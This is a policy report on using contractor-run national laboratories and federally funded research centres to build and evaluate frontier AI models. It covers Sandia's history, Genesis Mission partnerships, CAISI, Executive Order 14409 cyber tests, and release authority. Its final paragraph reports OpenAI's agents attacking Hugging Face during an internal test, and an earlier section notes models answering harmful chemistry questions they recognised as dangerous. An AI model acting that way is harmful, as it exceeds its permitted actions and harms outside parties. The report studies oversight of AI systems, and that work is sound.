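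AT&T kept its own business and staff largely separate from Sandia. Until 1983 it could not sell Sandia anything except communications equipment. The government decided whether to patent Sandia's inventions and who would own them, and AT&T got only a non-exclusive licence. In November 1949, 14 of Sandia's 1,742 employees came from AT&T's companies, and in 1987, 13 of 8,200 did, although they held many of the top jobs. AT&T therefore supplied managers and methods to a workforce that already existed. A new AI laboratory would have no existing workforce, so its operator would also have to supply most of the first researchers.

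In 1992 AT&T announced that it would stop managing Sandia when its contract ended. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab* reported that DOE had been pressing contractors to accept liability for accidents and pollution, and a Sandia vice president confirmed that this was one of AT&T's concerns. The company had also become more focused on profit. It received no fee to compensate it for the extra risk, so it had little reason to stay. Martin Marietta, which later became part of Lockheed Martin, took over on 1 October 1993.

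### Honeywell and its subsidiary

A Honeywell subsidiary, National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia, won the competition to run Sandia National Laboratories and took over on 1 May 2017. The managers expected all of the roughly 10,000 staff to stay, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. The laboratory suited Honeywell's existing business because the company already ran the NNSA's plant in Kansas City, which makes many of the parts that Sandia designs.

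Honeywell also earns fees through its subsidiary, which received $28.8 million for DOE work in fiscal 2021 and a fixed $10.1 million for work for other customers, according to figures in the Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-NA0003525* (2023). Together the two fees came to just under 1% of about $4 billion in work. About 70% of the available fee for DOE work was fixed, compared with roughly 30% at Los Alamos after 2005, so poor ratings would cost Honeywell less. In fiscal 2021 it earned 96% of the available fee.

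A legal boundary and a set of procedures separate the two companies. The contract includes a performance guarantee, which normally makes the parent responsible if its subsidiary fails, and a restriction on lobbying. The government had reason to worry about lobbying because in 2015 Sandia Corporation, then a Lockheed Martin subsidiary, paid $4.79 million to settle allegations that it had used federal money to lobby for renewal of its contract (Department of Justice, *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations*, 2015).

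The harder problem is that Honeywell can benefit from decisions its subsidiary makes at Sandia. An engineer there could choose a design that brings more work to Honeywell's plant in Kansas City. Sandia National Laboratories' *Fiscal Year 2019 Organizational Conflicts of Interest Disclosure Update Statement* (2019) explains how the subsidiary handles such conflicts. Staff take yearly training and report possible conflicts, and specialists propose a remedy, which goes automatically to the NNSA's on-site office. The subsidiary carried out 74 reviews that year, 14 of them involving Honeywell. It also agreed to record the technical reasons for each design instruction for the Kansas City plant.

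The NNSA did not approve the Kansas City plan until June 2019, more than two years after Honeywell took over, and then only conditionally. In the meantime, the subsidiary paid Northrop Grumman to review weapon designs as an independent third party, although Northrop was on Honeywell's team at Sandia and presumably shared in the fee. The subsidiary also wrote the disclosure statement, including the finding that it had followed its own rules. This does not show that Honeywell influenced a design, but it does show that a separate subsidiary still has its parent's interests and that the government needs reviewers who do not work for either company.

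On 23 November 2026 the NNSA published its reasons for extending the Sandia management contract without inviting other offers. The extension could last until April 2037 and be worth about $63.55 billion, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*.

### What AI companies already do at the laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply its reasoning models to Los Alamos, which runs them on a supercomputer called Venado. Researchers from Livermore and Sandia can use them too. The government owns the computer, Triad manages it as the laboratory's operator, and OpenAI keeps ownership of the models. Livermore offered Anthropic's Claude to about 10,000 staff in July 2025. Seven months later, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. A laboratory that depends on a licensed model can therefore lose it for reasons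 unrelated to research.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is much broader. DOE runs the program, which gives scientists access to AI and large computers. Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, wants it to double the productivity of American research within a decade. He told an audience in Chicago in November 2026 that DOE had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects with more than 70 institutions. Partners had contributed computing and technology worth $2.5 billion, according to MeriTalk, which co-hosted the event. In-kind contributions are easy to overvalue, so this figure is not comparable to a cash budget.

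*Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories lead 13 of the projects, on subjects such as fusion energy and nuclear fuel, and puts the whole mission at $5 billion. In October, DOE announced another $159 million in project awards, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). The NNSA has also hired Amazon's cloud business without competition, for up to $30.7 million, to process data in a trial called the "AWS Genesis Demonstrator", according to *NNSA Explores Pilot Project With AWS For Genesis, Fed Spending Site Says* (Defense Daily).

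DOE also plans to host private data centres. In July 2025 it chose four sites: the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It expected private developers to build and run the data centres, with new power supplies beside them.

| Arrangement | Site | Computers | Models and inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia under AT&T | Government | Government | Government controlled the patents, and AT&T had a licence |
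| OpenAI models at Los Alamos | Government | Government | OpenAI owns the models, and the laboratory uses them |
| Genesis projects | Each partner keeps its own | Government and partners | Teams typically own their inventions, and the government may use them |
| Data centres on DOE land | Government, which leases it | The developer or its customers | The company that trains them |

No AI company operates a government laboratory under any of the current arrangements. At Los Alamos an AI company is a supplier, and on DOE land it would be a tenant. Under Genesis, companies are research partners and can keep much more than AT&T could.

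The companies also gain scientific data from these partnerships. The laboratories hold decades of it, and their supercomputers can produce more by simulating things such as nuclear reactions and ageing materials. Companies running short of good training data cannot buy this anywhere else. AT&T had little to gain from running Sandia beyond goodwill, while an AI company could use what it learned in every product it sold.

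*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the security risks of such partnerships. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks, but much AI work takes place in less restricted systems nearby, so a spy who broke in to steal a company's model might also learn something about nuclear work. American officials might mistake commercial theft for an attempt to study nuclear weapons and retaliate more strongly. Wentz thinks the threat of stronger retaliation could deter some attackers, but it could also turn a theft into a crisis.

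Wentz also warns that each new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another way in. Hackers linked to China have already used stolen passwords for software services to reach valuable data. He wants strict identity checks for anyone who joins the government's planned science cloud, and he wants the most sensitive data to stay at the laboratories. His warning about weak partners is well supported by past breaches, such as the one at Anthropic in April 2026, which came through a contractor. His warning about escalation is more speculative, and he gives no example.

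### Three ways to bring the companies in

A sponsor could hire one company to run a federal site through a separate subsidiary, as the NNSA does with Honeywell. It could ask several companies to form a joint venture, like the ones that have run Los Alamos since 2006. Or it could set up a new operator and recruit the companies' staff, which is how the Air Force created the Aerospace Corporation.

A single company would be the quickest choice to run the laboratory. Its researchers already work together, and it could bring a working model and the code that trained it. But the government would favour one competitor over the others and would find the company very difficult to replace.

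A joint venture would spread the benefits, but the partners would have to cooperate. At Los Alamos, the partners had different skills, since the University of California knew the science and Bechtel knew engineering and construction. AI companies have similar skills and want the same customers, so each would be tempted to withhold its best people and methods. Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies formed in 1987 with Defense Department money, is a more promising precedent. It came to focus on the manufacturing equipment that all its members needed, while they kept their chip designs to themselves. A joint venture of AI companies might work for shared problems such as computer security or containment, but probably not for training the best possible model.

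A new operator would have no parent company to favour. However, it would attract far fewer researchers than Aerospace did, because Aerospace took over its predecessor's missile work, whereas the AI companies would keep their commercial work. The new operator would also have to license a model or train one from scratch. It would therefore be a poor choice for a sponsor that needs results quickly, but a better one for a laboratory that studies safety or security, where independence matters more than speed.

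### How one company could take the contract

Suppose DOE built an isolated computing cluster and asked one AI company to train models on it for the government. The company would set up a subsidiary with its own directors, staff and accounts. The government would own the site, the chips and the models.

The parent company's shareholders would want an explanation, as AT&T's did, because the fee would be too small to justify the contract on its own. The directors could cite access to the government's data and computing, and the national interest. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit, so a lawsuit against the decision would probably fail. Investors would still object to losing good researchers. They would also want a limit on any performance guarantee, because an unlimited one would make the whole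 company responsible for the laboratory.

The parent would keep selling its commercial products, as the FFRDC rules allow. AT&T's rule against selling to its own laboratory would be harder to copy, because the laboratory would start from the parent's model. The government could buy a licence to that model at a fixed price before signing the operating contract, so the subsidiary would have no reason to recommend more purchases later. The government should also buy the chips and any cloud services itself. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so an operator choosing a cloud provider could be choosing one of its parent's investors.

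**Rights to improvements** would probably be the most difficult term. AT&T's licence covered patents, which anyone could read. But if a researcher at the AI laboratory found a better training method, the government would probably want to keep it secret, and the parent would want to use it. A licence for the parent alone would give it an advantage that taxpayers had paid for. The contract could instead have the government keep sensitive methods inside the laboratory and license the others to every American developer on the same terms. This would be difficult to enforce because researchers remember what they learn. People on loan from the parent could agree to stay for at least two years and then wait some months before working on the parent's next commercial model.

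The contract alone would not be illegal, but the company's relationship with the government could become an issue in a later antitrust case. The Justice Department should state in writing, before the contract begins, that the laboratory will have no bearing on its decisions about the company. Wilson got only informal assurances, and people still argue about what he was promised. DOE should also publish its reasons for choosing the company, because rivals would ask whether it had won the work on merit.

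The conflicts of interest would be like those at Sandia and Kansas City. The laboratory might advise an agency that was about to buy AI systems, or see other companies' models. The simplest remedy is to forbid both. The Sandia contract required a conflicts plan within 60 days, yet the most important conflict took two years to resolve. DOE should therefore approve the plan before the subsidiary starts work, and a reviewer who has no business with the parent company should check the plan every year.

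Finally, the company would keep its own models. The laboratory would receive a copy, and the two versions would differ more with each round of training. The company could keep releasing its version without asking the sponsor, so the government would own a strong model but not control the strongest one. The two versions would also share weaknesses. If laboratory staff discovered that the original model could help someone build a weapon, the company would need to know because millions of customers might be using it, but the discovery might be classified. The contract should name people at the company with security clearances who could receive such warnings and act on them.

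### What forecasters expected

Few people who have studied the question expect the government to choose such an arrangement. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (about May 2025) describes a three-hour online workshop with staff from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Of the 26 people invited, 11 took part, including six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy.

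The participants assumed that by the end of 2035, someone in the United States would develop an AI system that made leading research teams ten times as fast at improving algorithms. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would be the first to build one. To count as government-led, a project had to let the government decide when to start and stop development and give it the finished model.

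| Way of building the system | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories, led by the government | 14% |
| One private company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised during the project | 4% |
| Company compelled by law to do the work | 3% |
| Any government-led project | 34% |

A contractor-run laboratory such as Livermore counted as a government laboratory, so one AI company running a federal site would belong in the 4% row. The 9% estimate was for a company working in its own laboratory. The consortium had the highest estimate partly because it was defined broadly, as any project with two or more laboratories, whoever owned them. That would include a joint venture that merged several companies' teams.

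Four participants doubted that government laboratories could catch up with the companies in computing and especially in talent. Four thought officials would favour a consortium to avoid choosing a single company, while two thought rivalry between the companies would make a consortium hard to run. One suggested that the government could ban private research on the most advanced systems and then hire the people who lost their jobs, an extreme way of creating a new operator.

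The participants were very unsure. Their average 90% confidence interval for the probability of any government-led project ran from 11% to 61%, and the experts' average estimate was 40%, compared with 28% for the forecasters. The organisers also showed them 35 earlier American technologies. The government had led 78% of the very large projects but only 23% of past AI advances, so an estimate based on these precedents depends largely on which group is used for comparison. With only 11 participants, the difference between 9% and 4% means little. The workshop took place before the Genesis Mission, but Genesis does not meet the definition because the government neither controls the companies' main training runs nor acquires the resulting models.

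### Control without a laboratory

The government may instead gain control of AI companies gradually. In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued for a broad concept of "soft nationalization", in which officials add controls one at a time as their security concerns grow and never formally take over a company. Similarly, four workshop participants thought the government would prefer to support private developers, and three thought it was more likely to acquire a powerful system after a company had built it.

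Events since then mostly fit this view. The government has bought models, put them on its own computers, offered companies land and data, discussed owning shares in them, and tried to punish Anthropic for refusing some military uses. Each step gave officials some influence, but none created a laboratory. A court overturned one of the two supply chain designations against Anthropic, which suggests that such controls may not keep accumulating. When several agencies put pressure on a company separately, none is clearly in charge, and it is much harder to hold any one of them to account than under an operating contract, where Congress can see which sponsor is responsible.

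Companies have their own reasons to avoid running a federal laboratory. AT&T left Sandia when the risks grew, and an AI company would face similar liability, detailed rules and very little profit. It would also worry about losing staff, since one workshop participant expected that nationalisation could lead many employees to resign in protest. But some executives are open to public ownership of the equipment. Sam Altman wrote on X in November 2025 that governments should not pick winners or losers, but that it might make sense for them to build and own AI infrastructure for their own benefit.

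Free-market critics such as Adam Thierer also object to the government picking winners. Their objection is strongest against a contract that gives one company exclusive access to public data and computing. It is much weaker against contractor operation itself, because contractors already run 16 of DOE's 17 laboratories, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*. A sponsor could reduce the unfairness by licensing the laboratory's unclassified methods to all developers, but the operator would then lose much of its commercial reason to accept the contract, and the fee would not make up for that loss.

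## Using FFRDCs and national laboratories to evaluate AI models

A laboratory that only tested models would avoid the worst problem of a laboratory that trained them, because a university or nonprofit could operate it as well as an AI company could. Several US government agencies already do some of this testing, but none of them can require a company to hand over an unreleased model.

### Who tests models now

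The Commerce Department founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it CAISI in June 2025, when it told the staff to focus on national security and foreign competition. By October 2026 it had changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the proposals to enlarge it still use the name CAISI. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists evaluations of what models can do in hacking, chemistry and biology, and describes companies' participation as voluntary.

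CAISI's access depends on agreements with the developers. The earliest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other leading companies and did nothing to make the results public. In May 2026 CAISI announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, CAISI will test these companies' models in classified environments and study versions with some or all of their safeguards removed. Testing without safeguards matters because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to, and someone who stole its weights could remove the refusal.

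CAISI also uses private partners. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about two-thirds. Models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose but still answered it. The partnership gave CAISI a test it might not have been able to afford alone. However, Scale sells data services to AI developers, and Meta, which trains frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025, and these ties would be a conflict of interest for an FFRDC.

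CAISI is in poor condition. A director appointed in April 2026 left within days, and the next resigned after a few months, so the head of NIST is running it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story published by La Nación, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A government loan brings the total for fiscal 2026 to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

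The national laboratories test AI models for nuclear risks because evaluators have to know which details would help someone build a bomb, and most of those details are secret. Anthropic has worked with the NNSA since 2024 to test its models' knowledge of nuclear weapons. In 2025, the NNSA and the laboratories helped the company build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, though it was evaluating its own product. Los Alamos also agreed with OpenAI in 2024 to study how much a model could help people with practical biology laboratory work.

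### Classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and it deals only with hacking. The text, in White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified set of tests, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary procedure, which has roughly these steps:

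1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is above the threshold.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The Commerce Department holds the agreements with the developers but has only a consulting role, through NIST. The order provided no new funding, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work.

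The NSA's director makes the key determination after consulting other officials. The wording is unclear about whether this means setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. If the NSA's testers underrated a model because they failed to bring out its full ability, the secrecy of the tests would hide the error.

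The NSA also has a use for the models. It breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting government ones, and a low threshold would give it early access to more models that are good at breaking in. Companies can decline to take part, which limits the danger. Giving one official the final decision also has some merit, since the failures at the nuclear sites often happened where several organisations shared responsibility. But a different official could set the standard.

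The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House did not publish the framework, although it is unclassified and only the tests and thresholds are secret. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

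More is known about what officials did while they were writing the framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week period in which only approved organisations could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Nobody published the criteria for approval. De Mooy thinks the companies complied because resisting would have hurt them more than complying, which is plausible, though they may also have shared some of the government's concern.

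Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government is not hiding a reliable test. In its view, the review mainly gives the government early warning of new ways to attack and defend computers, which the government would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy replies that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, with secret methods of assessment. Her argument is stronger, because a company could learn that a model was above the threshold without learning the test questions. However, hacking ability is harder than key length to express as a single number, so a public threshold would probably be cruder than the secret one.

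### The two proposals for FFRDCs

In the federation's October 2026 paper, Mingyan Liu proposes leaving the order in place and adding an outside assessor. The Defense Department would choose the assessor from its existing FFRDCs. Liu names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they know the agencies involved. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme in which independent assessors test cloud services before agencies approve them. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

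Liu's plan does not make clear whether the centres would only check the NSA's tests or also run them on each model. Checking the tests would be a small job for a few specialists, but running them on every covered model would take a permanent team, whose hours would count against Congress's ceiling on staff time at DOD's centres. The plan avoids the ban on new DOD centres because it only gives existing ones more work.

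The Federation of American Scientists' other proposal is a new centre, the National AI Laboratory, which the Commerce Department would sponsor. It would research how to measure AI models, test American and foreign ones, help write standards and advise on export controls. The federation argues that existing centres do not cover this work. The Software Engineering Institute works on defence software, and the cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs for NIST does not evaluate models in general.

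The federation describes two versions of the laboratory. The smaller, called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It could not do everything Commerce needs, but it would start sooner and show whether the idea worked. The federation's benchmark for the full laboratory is the Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. Both versions would need researchers, software developers, people to run the computers, and policy staff who could deal with industry.

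CAISI would supervise the new laboratory, which looks unrealistic at full size because CAISI has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and the laboratory would have 13 times its budget. Commerce would have to strengthen CAISI before justifying the larger laboratory. The smaller version is much closer to what CAISI could supervise today.

### Seventeen months to create a centre

Commerce would have to go through these steps to create either version:

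1. Show that no existing source can meet the need and that CAISI can judge the work.
2. Publish at least three notices over 90 days, in the Federal Register and on the government's contracting website, describing the centre and asking for comments.
3. Send the plan to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, for review.
4. Obtain money from Congress that is likely to continue.
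5. Choose an operator, then sign a contract and a sponsoring agreement of up to five years.
6. Get the Secretary's approval and notify the National Science Foundation.

The cybersecurity centre took 17 months to set up, from its first notice in April 2013 to MITRE's contract in September 2014. The Department of Homeland Security took a similar time with a centre that it announced in April 2008 and chose MITRE to run in 2009. The compulsory notices take only three months, so most of the 17 months presumably went on planning, choosing an operator and negotiating. A determined sponsor might save some of that time, but it would then have to wait for the operator to hire people and get them security clearances.

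Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about ten times between the first notice and the contract. But a centre has to be set up only once, and much of what it builds outlasts any one model. The Institute for Progress expects that good tests can run for many years before they need major changes. Testers still have to experiment with each new model to find the tools and prompts that bring out its full ability.

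The seven weeks that a typical model stays in the lead matter more for the speed of each test. A review that used all 30 days allowed under the executive order would take up about three-fifths of that time. Companies would have a strong reason to skip a voluntary review that was regularly that slow. A testing centre therefore needs permanent staff who can start on the day a model arrives, and it should begin with early versions of the model where the developer allows it.

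Commerce could start sooner by giving preliminary work to the cybersecurity centre, provided the work fitted that centre's existing purpose. It could also create the small laboratory first and expand it later, though it would have to justify the laboratory again if it changed the laboratory's basic purpose.

### A larger CAISI

The simplest alternative is to give CAISI more money. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress estimates that basic evaluations would cost $26 million and that doing everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI would cost $84 million. The institute allows about $350,000 for each technical employee, including a salary of $195,200, and says senior researchers would need more. The United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its testing institute as a share of the government's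 budget.

The Federation of American Scientists also published a memo proposing an enlarged "CAISI+". The organisation would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost an estimated $67–155 million a year. Its director would have a direct line to the President and the National Security Council for urgent warnings. The plan would take more than 18 months to complete, so it is no faster than a new FFRDC, although CAISI could keep testing in the meantime.

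CAISI+ would need special authority to hire quickly and pay more than the usual federal scale. If Congress granted this, an FFRDC would lose its main advantage. Federal employees would also be better placed to exercise legal powers. But an administration can redirect or dismiss the leaders of a government office much more easily than it can replace the operator of an FFRDC, as CAISI's changes of director in 2026 show.

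### The accord's auditor

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, according to Head Topics' *CAISSI Stops Publishing Research Amid Leadership Vacuum and White House Oversight Shift*, a condensed version of the Associated Press's November story.

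An auditor of internal controls would normally check whether a company had followed its own procedures, such as testing a model before release or restricting access to the weights. These checks are useful, but they do not measure what the model can do. The company would presumably also choose and pay its auditor, and could later replace it with a more agreeable one. Accounting has the same problem. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts, and Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

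A public testing body could do something similar for AI by retesting a sample of models that auditors had passed. Congress may also require audits. Democrats won both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

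| Option | Yearly cost | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | $10–15 million | Commerce | Too small, with no permanent head |
| Larger CAISI | $26–155 million | Commerce | Federal hiring rules and political control |
| Existing DOD centres | No public estimate | DOD | The sponsor wants to use the models |
| Small National AI Laboratory | A few tens of millions | Commerce | Cannot cover every subject |
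| Full National AI Laboratory | About $130 million | Commerce | CAISI is too small to supervise it |
| Accord's auditor | No public estimate | Probably the company | The company can change auditors |

The options can be combined, and a sensible order would be to enlarge CAISI, give the existing centres a few specific tasks and then create the small laboratory. In the meantime, private auditors could check procedures at every company, since that work would take more people than any of the public bodies has.

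### How independent an FFRDC would be

Liu's main argument for the existing centres is that they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. This is an advantage over auditors paid by developers, but it does not show that the centres would be neutral.

All four of the centres she names work for DOD, as does the NSA. The NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, which would therefore be checking the standards of the agency that approves its work and budget. RAND's trouble over the B-70 bomber shows what can happen to a centre that disappoints its sponsor. DOD has also spent much of 2026 in a legal fight with Anthropic, so the company would have reason to doubt an unfavourable rating, as its competitors would a favourable one if the dispute were settled.

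Commerce has a different bias. The federation presents its laboratory partly as a way to increase exports of American AI and win wider trust for it. A sponsor that promotes American models would not welcome a finding that one of them was dangerous, and it might be too quick to accept bad news about a Chinese one. Staff who reported honest results could still face pressure over which models to test and what to publish.

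White House control is a more immediate concern. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and the anonymous accounts include no example of a changed result. An FFRDC's employees would be further from the White House, but Commerce would still receive their reports and could decide not to publish them.

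The national laboratories have closer ties to AI developers than DOD's centres do. Los Alamos uses OpenAI's models in its research, and AI companies are partners in the Genesis Mission. A laboratory that relied on a company's model every day might hesitate to rate that model poorly. Officials have also discussed the government taking shares in AI companies. This would weaken the claim that an FFRDC has no financial link to developers, because its only customer would own part of the companies the FFRDC assessed.

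The contract could let the centre choose a fifth of its tests itself and require it to publish a summary of every completed evaluation on a fixed date, whether or not the sponsor liked the result. Two centres with different sponsors could test the most important models separately. A difference between their findings would at least alert Congress that someone had made a mistake or applied pressure.

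### Access to weights and computing

Evaluators can test a model on the developer's computers, as ordinary customers do, or run their own copy of the weights. Testing on the developer's computers is cheaper and doesn't require moving the weights, and the developer can switch off the safeguards for the testers. But the developer could see the questions unless it agreed not to look, which is unacceptable for tests based on nuclear secrets. It could also train its next model on them.

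Holding a copy of a model's weights lets evaluators look inside the model, retrain it to see whether its refusals are easy to remove, and confirm that they are testing the version the company plans to release. According to the CAISI+ memo, foreign spies would target a government copy, so CAISI should not hold weights until it has a cluster that could resist attacks by a leading state. Until then, CAISI would rely on agreements with developers and borrow classified computers from the national laboratories. DOE is probably the best host for the most sensitive tests, because its laboratories already guard both the nuclear data and the classified computers.

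The hardware is affordable. The CAISI+ memo cites an estimate that a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, when xAI already had 200,000 in one data centre. The Institute for Progress budgets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or a little under $6 million a year for its $84 million version of CAISI. That may be too little now that a single test can involve many AI agents working for hours. Developers could let the centre run tests on their machines for free, but the amount of testing it could do would then depend on them.

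### Secret findings

A company has to know what is wrong with a model before it can fix the problem. Under the executive order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and a company whose engineers have no clearances might learn only that its model was above the threshold. The NNSA handled this better with Anthropic's classifier by turning secret knowledge into a list of warning signs that the company's engineers could use, without explaining all the science behind it. This approach takes extra work from the few people who know the secrets, and it may not be possible for every finding.

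Some secrecy also makes the tests more accurate. Developers can train models, deliberately or by accident, on widely published questions, which makes the scores much less meaningful. A separate NIST evaluation programme keeps its own data, apparently for this reason. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the data as exclusive. A centre could keep its questions secret and still publish which models it had tested, the subjects it had covered, how much access it had and whether each model was above the threshold. The public cannot get even this information about the tests under the executive order.

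### The power to stop a release

An evaluation has little effect if the company can ignore it. The executive order's section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release, and CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so the government's formal testing procedure cannot stop a company. Officials did take Anthropic's models offline for 19 days, but they did so through export controls and without a published standard.

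An FFRDC could not have this power itself, because federal contracting rules allow only government officials to make decisions such as granting or refusing a licence. The Aerospace Corporation advises on whether a military satellite is ready for launch, and an officer decides. This arrangement works partly because the government is paying for the launch. A commercial model belongs to the company, so an official who wanted to delay its release would need authority from Congress or a broad reading of an existing law.

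The CAISI+ memo recommends that the White House review existing emergency powers and report where it needs new ones, perhaps including a right to obtain models for testing. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. A workable law from Congress would need a published threshold, a deadline for each test and a named official who could delay a release only on the basis of a written finding. The company should be able to appeal to a court quickly, since it could lose its lead during a mistaken delay of a few weeks.

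The law would also have to cover models that a company uses internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review that began shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.
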